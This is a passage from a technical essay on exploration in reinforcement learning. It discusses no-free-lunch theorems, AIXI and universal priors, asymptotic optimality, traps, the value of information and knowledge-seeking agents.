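is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. Averaged over all functions, a method that always climbs towards higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that always descends.

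The theorem counts only distinct tries, so it does not rule out gains from repeating a successful one. Suppose a full box yields one coin every time the agent opens it, and the agent has three openings. Under the uniform prior, opening three different boxes yields 1.5 coins on average, and so does opening one box three times. But an agent that stays with a full box and leaves an empty one averages 2.125 coins. How the agent exploits what it finds therefore affects its average, although which unopened box it tries next does not. The advantage disappears only if the contents can change between openings in any way at all, and the agent considers all such rules of change equally likely. Each opening then has an even chance of yielding a coin, whatever the agent has seen, and every policy averages 1.5 coins.

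### When the order matters

Now suppose that exactly one box is full, the left one with probability one half and each of the others with probability one quarter. An agent that opens the left box first needs 1.75 openings on average to find the full box, while one that opens the left box last needs 2.25.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that all search orders do equally well if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. For the boxes, this means the prior can depend on how many are full but not on which. The uniform prior meets this condition, and so do many others. If one box is full and is equally likely to be any of the three, every order takes two openings on average to find it. If the boxes are either all full or all empty, the agent learns what is in every box from a single opening,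 and the order still makes no difference.

The condition rarely holds. When the agent considers all functions in a set equally likely and rules out the rest, the set must contain every rearrangement of each of its members. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 possible sets qualify for three boxes, and about one in 10³⁰⁵ for ten boxes. Ordinary assumptions, such as a limit on how much neighbouring options can differ in value, violate the condition.

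This supports the main reply to the theorem, which is that the world is not uniformly random, but the reply is incomplete without an account of how the world departs from uniform randomness. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that averaging over priors instead of functions gives a similar theorem. If one algorithm does better than another under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. For example, the prior that favours the left box has a mirror image that favours the right box, under which the agent should start on the right. Someone who knows only that the prior is not uniform has no reason to prefer either side.

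Wolpert and Macready express the point geometrically. An algorithm's average performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the algorithm's success on it. The algorithm does well if it succeeds on the problems that the prior makes probable. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that match an implicit prior over the instances researchers care about, though this prior is hard to specify exactly.

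Two algorithms can perform equally well on average even if one beats the other by a wide margin on a few functions and loses by a little on many. Wolpert accepts that such comparisons can favour one algorithm, but argues that under conventional Bayesian decision theory they give no reason to prefer it. These comparisons matter more to someone who uses the worst-case criterion.

### A prior over every computable environment

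The most ambitious attempt to specify how the world departs from randomness is to assume that simple environments are more likely than complicated ones. An *environment* is any rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. It need not be a Markov decision process, since these probabilities can depend on the whole history. A *universal prior* gives positive weight to every environment that a program can compute. A standard choice gives environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

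Such a prior violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. In a row of a thousand boxes, a short program can fill every second box. Most other ways of filling five hundred boxes have no pattern, so they need a program of nearly a thousand bits. The prior therefore gives the regular arrangement far more weight than most of the others, even though they are all permutations of one another.

In 2000 Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that acts Bayes-optimally under a universal prior. No program can compute its actions, but theorists have used it as an ideal. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. By definition, AIXI gets the highest score. If any Bayesian agent could explore well in general, one would expect AIXI to do so.

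However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. This is a minor problem for prediction. When a predictor with a universal prior forecasts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, its number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the language changes the complexity only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no comparable protection. This is because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

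### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy. They start with a computable policy π, however bad. In the two-door corridor, π might be "always open the left door", which yields 6 coins each time, even though the right door may yield 10. Let ξ be the average of all the environments, weighted by an ordinary universal prior.

The next step is to define another environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the first time the agent does anything else, ν gives a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell". Their class of environments includes those that a program can only approximate from below, so ν belongs to it.

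Finally, they mix ν and ξ with weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. Every environment in the class still has positive weight, so the result is another universal prior, which they call the *dogmatic prior*.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in ν. Suppose rewards are scaled so that every policy has a value between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects a value of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, for a weighted average of less than 0.01. If it follows π, it expects the value that ξ predicts for π, so following π is the only optimal choice as long as that value is above 0.01. In the corridor, where 10 coins count as 1, the left door is worth about 0.6, so the agent never opens the right door.

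Experience does not correct the agent either. As long as it follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them at 100 to 1. Even after opening the left door a million times, the agent is exactly as sure as it was at the start that opening the right door would be ruinous. Only opening the right door could disprove this belief, and the belief itself gives the agent a strong reason not to open it.

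This failure is harder to correct than the one in Fudenberg and He's two-armed example, where the agent expected to learn something about the other arm by pulling the worse one. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent gets no evidence about ν from following its policy.

The agent's predictions about the results of its own policy converge to the truth, but it doesn't learn what results other policies would have. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π and predicts a third of the bits correctly, although tossing a coin would get half of them right on average.

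### Every policy is optimal under some prior

It follows that for any computable policy and any positive margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's reward is within that margin of the policy's reward in every environment. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy, at least in the situations it leads to. Under some universal priors, doing nothing has almost the highest possible intelligence score. AIXI built with an unlucky prior can get close to the lowest possible score when it is scored with an ordinary prior.

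Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Each program begins with a string of random bits, one for each step of the agent's life, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. The environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, so all policies have the same expected reward. A universal prior can therefore lead to the same no-free-lunch conclusion it was meant to avoid.

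A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets it when the class contains all computable environments. If another policy does better than π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate π.

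Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these priors are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. One proposal is to accept only programming languages that are easy to translate to and from a standard language. The dogmatic prior does fairly well on this test. With ε = 0.01, its language can run any program written in the standard language with at most 7 extra bits. Translating the other way takes roughly as many bits as it takes to describe π, ε and the standard language, which is not many if π is as simple as "always open the left door". The test also depends on which language one calls standard.

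The theorems show that giving every environment some weight is not enough to make an agent explore, but they do not show that agents with sensible priors behave dogmatically. How much an agent explores depends on how much weight it gives to the possibility that experiments are disastrous. Leike and Hutter mention an important exception, the class of Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. In this class, a Bayes-optimal agent whose effective horizon grows without limit learns to act optimally, whatever weights its prior gives to the members of the class.

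### Learning to act optimally in the end

A different standard asks only that the agent learn to act optimally eventually, in every environment of some class. This is *asymptotic optimality*. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward available in the true environment after history h, and let Vᵖ(h) be what the agent's policy gets from there, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions:

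- *strong*: the gap V*(h) − Vᵖ(h) goes to zero as time passes
- *weak*: the average of this gap over all the steps so far goes to zero

A weakly optimal agent can make bad mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet even the weak standard, because in some environments it stops exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a small example with the same behaviour in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action A always gives a reward of ½. Action B gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability ½ to B never giving a reward and spreads the rest over the possible starting steps, with less on later ones. At γ = 0.9, trying B once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries B at step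 100 and gets nothing, the probability that B will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try then has a value of at most 0.455, so the agent always chooses A after that, even if B starts giving rewards at step 200.

Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal if the class contains all deterministic computable environments and the discounting is computable. Suppose "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually earn close to ½, so from some time on it never goes down for long stretches. Now change the environment so that, after this time, a long enough run of downs leads to a reward of 1 forever. The policy never makes such a run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments. In the new one it gets at most ½, when at least ¾ is available.

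No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 only for actions that the policy doesn't choose. If the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. With a constant discount factor, however, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. Given a fixed list of environments, it usually acts as though the first one that fits its experience were the true one. At step t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long run of the right actions.

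Randomness also makes strong asymptotic optimality possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that achieves it, provided its horizon does not keep growing. Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible in 2015. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often, but it never stops for good, because the sum ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. There is therefore no final exploration after which the environment could change.

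Exploring at a rate of 1/t is not enough by itself. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent explores it about once on average and may miss it. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. It considers exploratory plans of every length and picks those with the greatest expected *information gain*, which measures how much its beliefs are likely to change. Under the priors they allow, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so its exploration gradually dies out.

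Inq nearly has a reward-independent exploration drive. Its exploratory plans do not depend on reward, though it maximises expected reward the rest of the time. The guarantee also holds for any of these priors that gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so a heavy weight on hell could delay Inq's learning but not prevent it.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap of Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. The paper studies a version that draws a new sample from the posterior once per effective horizon. This version is not strongly optimal, as a counterexample in the paper shows. The agent keeps returning to a locked path in case it has just opened, and each visit creates a gap of at least 0.045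 at γ = 0.9. These visits become rarer but never stop. The paper leaves open whether the method is weakly optimal, but both of Cohen and colleagues' papers report that it is.

Leike and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling is more reward-oriented than methods that maximise information gain, because it tries only policies that would be optimal in some possible environment. But it can still explore far too much. Suppose an agent has a hundred pulls, one arm gives a reward of 0.999, one of a hundred other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm and loses a total of 0.1 compared with always pulling the best arm, while Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 50.

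None of these results limits how long the learning takes. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes.

### Traps

A more serious weakness of asymptotic optimality is that it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. If the agent enters a room that it can never leave and that never gives any reward, its gap is zero from then on, because nothing it could do there would be better. Lattimore and Hutter note that both of their definitions count such an agent as optimal. A situation in which the agent has irreversibly lost reward that was once available is called a *trap*.

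Regret does include the loss, because it compares the agent with one that acted optimally from the start. But if traps are possible, no agent can keep its regret low in every environment. Suppose the agent faces two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other leads to a room that gives no reward, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it goes left, it loses 1 per step forever in the environment where the reward is on the right. If it tosses a fair coin, it loses ½ per step on average in both environments.

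*Sublinear* regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no agent can guarantee it in general environments, because some contain traps. Leike and colleagues recover the guarantee by assuming that the environment has no lasting traps. Roughly, however badly the agent has behaved, switching to the optimal policy must let it regain nearly all of the lost value, and the shortfall must vanish over time. Under that assumption and some conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret.

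Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues object in their 2020 paper that this rules out danger by assumption. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse on other noise, but one designed for a world where every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically if some are not.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

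The same paper proves that traps are almost unavoidable for an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible, roughly, if after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. The term would be odd for a chess program, but it suits a person or an autopilot, who would have lost most of their normal abilities if no sequence of actions could cause their destruction.

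The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". An agent already assured of such reward would have little to gain from trying anything else. Even if heaven exists, the theorem's conclusion holds for the asymptotically optimal agents known so far, because they keep experimenting.

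The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every computable course of action that it has unlimited opportunities to take. Suppose an agent has leapt from a certain cliff ten times and survived, and then never leaps again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable environment is identical except that the eleventh leap brings maximal reward forever. Because the agent never takes that leap, its experience is the same in both environments. In the second, it repeatedly passes up a much better policy, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore leap an eleventh time, and the same argument applies to every later leap.

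If each leap has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 leaps is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving an endless series is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunities run out, and then it counts as incapacitated. A similar result holds for a weakly optimal agent, but the theorem covers only opportunities that recur in at least a fixed share of steps.

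An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle whether it could fly if it jumped from high enough. One author recalls wondering this about himself as a child. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing a great deal.

The theorem applies only to agents that must eventually do well in every computable environment, including those where repeating a dangerous action eventually brings a very large reward. An agent that can rule out such environments in advance has no need to try the action. A Bayes-optimal agent can consider them possible and still avoid the action, because it weighs a tiny chance of that reward against a much larger chance of ruin. AIXI may stop exploring for this reason, and Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable given their theorem.

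But refusing to experiment is also what went wrong under the dogmatic prior. Suppose the left door gives the same modest reward in two environments, while the right door leads to a large reward in the first and a trap in the second. Never opening the right door is a serious mistake in the first environment and wise in the second, but the agent's experience is identical in both, so it cannot tell which one it is in. Whether its caution is sensible depends on the prior, and an agent that ignored the prior and opened every door would eventually open one that leads to a trap.

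Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that, if its horizon stays bounded, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that Mentee will do better than its mentor, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor already knowing which experiments to avoid.

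## Measuring information without a reward

The agent Inq eventually learns to act optimally in every computable environment. When it explores, it ignores reward and follows the plans from which it expects the most information. This treats information as a single quantity that can be measured regardless of what the information is for. Statisticians and economists have worked out to what extent this is true.

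### Free evidence

The strongest general case for seeking information is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone who already has a probability for a claim should collect more evidence. Good answered that an agent that maximises expected utility, which plays the same role here as reward, never does worse on average by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson had made much the same argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

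Let p(s) be the agent's probability for state s, and let u(a, s) be the utility of act a in that state. The theorem compares deciding now with deciding after seeing a result e:

maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)

The agent could always ignore the result and get the left-hand side on average, so choosing the best act after each result can't do worse on average. The two sides are equal if the original choice is still optimal after every possible result.

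The theorem requires that getting the evidence take no time, money or other resources. Looking at the evidence must not affect the events that determine how well each act turns out, a condition that Gallow's paperclip example breaks. The agent must also update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility with the same utility function afterwards. The conclusion is "clearly false" without such conditions, according to the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

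In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) notes that other theories of rational choice give different results. One of them, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets an agent weight a chance of doing better by less than its probability. Suppose an agent squares such probabilities. It has one opening left, the left door holds 6 coins, and the right door holds 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The agent values the right door at 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so it chooses that door. A free hint would move the probability to 0.85 or 0.75 with equal chances. At 0.75 the agent would value the right door at only 5.6 and switch to the left. With the hint, it therefore has a 0.925 chance of at least 6 coins and a 0.425 chance of 10, which it values at 0.925² × 6 + 0.425² × 4, or about 5.9. Because this is less than 6.4, the agent would rather not hear the hint. *Can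 free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single one, under the plausible decision theories available for them.

Even where it holds, Good's theorem gives only the sign of the value of information, not its size. An agent needs to know the size because nearly all exploration requires giving something up, and because an agent that can make only one of several observations has to identify the most valuable one.

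### Garbled experiments

In statistics, an *experiment* is anything that produces results with probabilities that depend on the state. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell asked when one experiment is at least as useful as another to everybody, whatever decisions they face. His theorem is that this happens exactly when the second experiment is a *garbled* version of the first, meaning that one could produce its results by randomly scrambling the results of the first without knowing the state. If A(i | s) and B(j | s) are the probabilities of each experiment's results in state s, there must be scrambling probabilities M(j | i), the same for every state, such that

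B(j | s) = Σᵢ A(i | s) M(j | i)

For example, suppose one test of which door is right gives the correct answer nine times in ten, and another gives it seven times in ten. Anyone with the first test can imitate the second by reversing a random quarter of its answers, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The first test is therefore at least as useful for any purpose. The other half of the theorem, which is harder to prove, is that if no scrambling turns the first experiment into the second, the second is more useful for some decision.

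This ordering needs no reward function, but it leaves most pairs of experiments unranked. For example, a test might sort four possible states into groups and report, without error, which group contains the true state. Thirteen such tests give some information about the state without always identifying it. They form 78 pairs, but only 18 can be ranked by Blackwell's theorem, because one of these tests ranks above another only if it draws all the same distinctions and more. Seven of the thirteen sort the states into just two groups, and no two of those seven can be ranked.

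### Two tests and three bets

To rank the remaining pairs, one needs a number. The usual choice is *entropy*, which measures the uncertainty in a belief q as

H(q) = −Σₛ qₛ log₂ qₛ

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and 2 bits when four states are equally likely. The *information gain* of a test is how much the agent expects the test to reduce entropy.

Suppose test X reveals whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. It always leaves two equally likely states, with an entropy of 1 bit, so its information gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Test Y reveals whether the state is 1. A quarter of the time it is, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, three equally likely states remain, with an entropy of 1.585 bits, so the information gain is 2 − 0.75 × 1.585 = 0.811 bits, which makes Y less informative than X by this measure.

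Now let the agent bet, with a payment of 1 for a correct answer. The table gives its chance of being right.

| Bet | No test | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it state 1? | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Which half is it in? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Which state is it? | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the first bet, X is worth nothing and Y is worth 0.25. X doesn't help because "no" is the best bet if the state is 3 or 4, and no other bet does better if it is 1 or 2. For the second bet, X is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.25. For the third, the two tests are worth the same. An agent that always chose the test with the higher information gain would choose X for all three bets, even though X is worth nothing for the first.

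Other measures of uncertainty are also reasonable, such as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 1 minus the sum of their cubes. Like entropy, both treat all four states alike, equal zero at certainty, and never rise on average when evidence comes in. With squares, X and Y each reduce uncertainty by 0.25. With cubes, X reduces it by 0.19 and Y by 0.27, so Y is more informative. Someone who wants to "seek information" therefore has to choose a measure first, even if no state matters more than any other.

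### The decision behind each measure

In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot connected measures of uncertainty with decisions. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the connection in a general form. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as

C(q) = E_q[ maxₐ u(a, s) ] − maxₐ E_q[ u(a, s) ]

which is how much more the agent would get on average if it learned the state before choosing. In the two-door corridor with one opening left, this is the 2 coins that a look through the keyhole is worth.

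For every decision problem, C is zero at certainty and *concave*, which means evidence never raises it on average. Conversely, every concave function that is zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica describe this as essentially a restatement of a well-known result. Their main contribution concerns the amount of information in a particular piece of news. They show that the average amount of information equals the average fall in uncertainty exactly when both measures come from the same decision problem.

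This excludes some measures that look sensible, such as the distance between the old belief and the new one. Suppose an agent starts at a probability of 0.5. If it learns the truth at once, its belief moves by 0.5. If it first gets a clue that takes it to 0.25 or 0.75, and then learns the truth, its belief moves by 0.25 and then by 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. An agent rewarded for how far its belief moves would therefore earn more on average by learning the same fact in two steps. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no measure that is a true distance can be the value of information in any decision problem.

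Entropy corresponds to a gambler's decision problem. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on the four states and pays 4 coins for each coin staked on the true one. The gambler must stake all his money but can divide it among the states. He maximizes the average logarithm of his final wealth, which makes his money grow fastest over many rounds. After test X, he puts half on each of the two remaining states and always doubles his money, so log₂ of his wealth rises by 1. After test Y, he quadruples his money a quarter of the time and otherwise multiplies it by 4/3, so log₂ of his wealth rises by 0.811 on average. These increases equal the two tests' information gains in bits. A gambler who maximizes his average wealth instead has no reason to prefer X, because he doubles his money on average with either test.

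Frankel and Kamenica also note that entropy cannot be the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem with finite utilities. The first gambler's utilities are not all finite, because he regards staking nothing on the true state as infinitely bad (the logarithm of zero is minus infinity).

When there are only two states, every such measure breaks down into simple choices between two acts, each with a cutoff probability at which the agent should switch. If the left door holds 6 coins and the right door holds either 10 or none, the agent should switch to the right door once the probability that it holds 10 passes 0.6. News has value for this choice only if it moves the agent across that cutoff, as a move from 0.55 to 0.65 does and a move from 0.50 to 0.55 does not. A measure of uncertainty is a weighted sum over the choices at all possible cutoffs r. Equal weights give the measure based on squares,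 up to a scaling factor. Entropy uses the weights 1/(r(1 − r)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1, so it gives great importance to choices where the best act changes only when the agent is nearly certain of the state.

Equal weights can be read as a prior over reward functions. An agent that doesn't know which two-way choice it will face, and considers all cutoffs equally likely, should measure information by the squares. Entropy does not correspond to any such prior, because its weights add up to infinity.

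A drive to gain information is therefore coherent, since we would expect it from an agent whose reward function underlies the chosen measure. But this is one reward function among many, and an agent with a different one has no reason to adopt it.

### Agents with no other goal

Some theorists have built agents with exactly this reward function. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, so it needs no teacher to give it rewards. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes three versions, which in implementation differ from the ordinary Bayesian agent only in their utility functions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also discusses these agents' utility functions among the alternatives proposed for AIXI.

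Making knowledge the goal removes the conflict between exploring and exploiting, since an agent that explores is already doing what it is scored on. It also makes up for a weakness of AIXI, which generally does not learn the results of actions it doesn't take. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent that does learn these results and whose utility is its information gain, measured by entropy.

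The dogmatic prior stops AIXI from ever opening the right door, but it doesn't stop an information-seeking agent. An agent that is 99 per cent sure the door leads to ruin still expects to gain about 0.08 bits by finding out. Once it has opened the left door often enough, it expects to learn less than that from opening the left door again, so it opens the right one.

Orseau and colleagues also prove that their agent avoids inescapable traps. It avoids them because there is nothing more to learn inside, whereas a reward-seeking agent avoids them to protect its reward. Their agent would prefer a room full of unfamiliar machinery to a comfortable room it already understood, even if entering the first cost it every coin it had.

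Such an agent's exploration depends heavily on its *model class*, the set of hypotheses it considers possible. Aslanides and colleagues put information-seeking agents in a ten-by-ten maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward three times in four. In one set of runs, the agent knew the layout and was unsure only where the dispenser was, so it had at most 100 hypotheses to distinguish, or 6.6 bits to learn. Once it found the dispenser, its uncertainty fell to zero and it wandered at random. In another set, the agent was unsure what each tile contained. In one of these runs, it found the dispenser early but kept exploring, and had seen over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. The utility function was the same in both sets, and only the model class differed.

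The agent also gains nothing from testing a hypothesis outside its class. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies these experiments, notes that no observation can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Exploration driven by information therefore needs a prior as much as Bayes-optimal exploration does.

### Noise and trivia

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that his first agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", a flaw that many curious programs share.

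The reason is that this agent seeks surprise. One version gets a utility of −log P(e) for an observation e, so improbable observations score highest. But an observation can be hard to predict either because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in or because the environment itself is random:

entropy of the observation = expected information gain + average randomness within each environment

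A toss of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the first toss of a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The toss teaches the agent nothing about the fair coin, but it gives the agent 1 bit of information about the other coin by revealing which kind it is. In a deterministic environment, all uncertainty about an outcome comes from not knowing the environment, so seeking surprise is the same as seeking information.

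Aslanides and colleagues tested this too. In the maze with the known layout, the surprise-seekers stayed at the dispenser after finding it, because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-seeker explored slightly more of the maze. The difference was much larger when the agents were unsure about every tile.

An agent that seeks information gain will ignore pure noise, but it may still spend time learning useless facts. Suppose a television shows one of 256 patterns at each glance. If the agent knows that the patterns are equally likely, each glance has 8 bits of surprise but no information gain. If it does not know their frequencies, and its prior is uniform over all possible sets of frequencies, the first glance has an information gain of 0.61 bits. The first pull of an untested arm, with the belief Beta(1,1), has a gain of only 0.28 bits. An agent that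 always took the most informative next step would therefore spend its first few hundred glances on the television before trying the arm, even though the pattern frequencies are of no use to anyone who only wants the arm's rewards.

Engineers usually combine the two aims. They add a *curiosity bonus* to the task's reward, often based on information gain, on how rarely the agent has seen a situation, or on the agent's own prediction errors. Prediction errors have the same weakness for noise as surprise does. (Other methods spread the agent's visits evenly over states, or learn the bonus itself from experience.)

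Such a bonus can guide exploration well. The first pull has an information gain of 0.007 bits for the well-tested arm, 0.28 for the untested arm and 1 for the all-or-nothing arm, the same order as the learning components of their Gittins indices. But narrowing the gap between the rewards for success and failure shrinks the learning component and does not change the information gain. The designer would have to reduce the bonus to match, which requires knowing the reward function.

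A safer combination is to seek information only at intervals. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which maximises expected reward except when it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount, in which case it follows an information-seeking policy for one effective horizon. The threshold falls towards zero, but so does the share of time spent exploring, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. Each period of exploration ignores reward, although exploring helps the agent obtain reward in the long run.

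### A separate rule for curiosity

Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, make the most direct case for separating information from reward. They conjecture that all exploration is a search for information, and that reward value doesn't matter to it. They argue that information differs from reward in two ways. Sharing an idea doesn't leave you with less of it, as sharing a potato chip does. Being told the capital of the United States a second time also has no value, whereas a second chip is as good as the first.

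They define the value of an observation solely by how it changes the agent's memory. This value is zero if nothing changes and is never negative. It rises with how specific the change is and shrinks as learning proceeds. If the memory is a probability distribution, they say, the value reduces to information gain. The agent explores whenever the value of information, minus a small "boredom" threshold, exceeds the reward, and otherwise follows a reward-maximising policy. They prove that the exploration policy visits every state and keeps returning until there is nothing more to learn, and that both policies achieve their own optimum.

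The proofs assume a finite number of states, deterministic transitions and an infinite horizon. They depend mostly on the infinite horizon, because a finite period of exploration takes up a vanishing share of an endless run, so even a wasteful search does not lower the average reward. But when ten openings remain and the right door holds either 5 coins or 3, the rule can still send the agent to look, and the agent loses at least one coin to learn something it cannot use. Visiting every state is also impossible if some doors lock behind the agent, and unwise if one of the states destroys it.

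The rule also compares two quantities that have no common unit. If the reward is 1 and the next observation is worth 1.2 bits, the agent explores. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same observation is worth 0.83 nats, and the agent takes the reward. Peterson and Verstynen present the rule as maximising the total of information value and reward. That total is a single objective that adds bits to reward at a fixed conversion rate, which someone has to choose.

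The boredom threshold, meant to deal with noise, raises a similar difficulty. It must be higher than the small fluctuations that randomness causes in the agent's memory but lower than the value of anything worth finding out, so choosing it well requires some knowledge of the environment.

The argument is more persuasive for an agent that has plenty of time, can undo its mistakes, and does not yet know what tasks it will face. It would build what Peterson and Verstynen call a general, reward-independent memory of the world, which it could use for many tasks.

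### Uncertainty that bears on reward

Another way to measure how much remains to be explored is to count only the uncertainty that matters for reward. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives an example with three arms whose rewards average 0.6, 0.5 and −1 and vary equally. Each arm offers the same amount of information, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third arm at a constant rate, long after it is clear that the arm is bad. A good agent would pull it less and less often and concentrate on telling the first two apart.

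Leike's measure, *exploration potential*, is

EP = Σ_ν w(ν) · | V_ν(π_ν) − V̂(π_ν) |

Here w(ν) is the agent's current probability for environment ν, and π_ν is the best policy for ν. V_ν(π_ν) is what this policy would earn in ν, and V̂(π_ν) is what the agent currently predicts it would earn. The measure is high if a policy that might be best could earn much more or much less than the agent expects.

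Suppose the right door in the corridor holds either 10 coins or nothing, at even odds. If it holds 10, the best policy is to open it, which yields 10 coins per opening, 5 more than the agent predicts. If it holds nothing, the best policy is to open the left door, which yields the 6 coins the agent predicts. The exploration potential is the average of these two gaps, 2.5 coins per opening. If the right door holds 5 or 3 coins instead, the left door is best either way and the exploration potential is zero. Opening the right door gives 1 bit of information in both examples.

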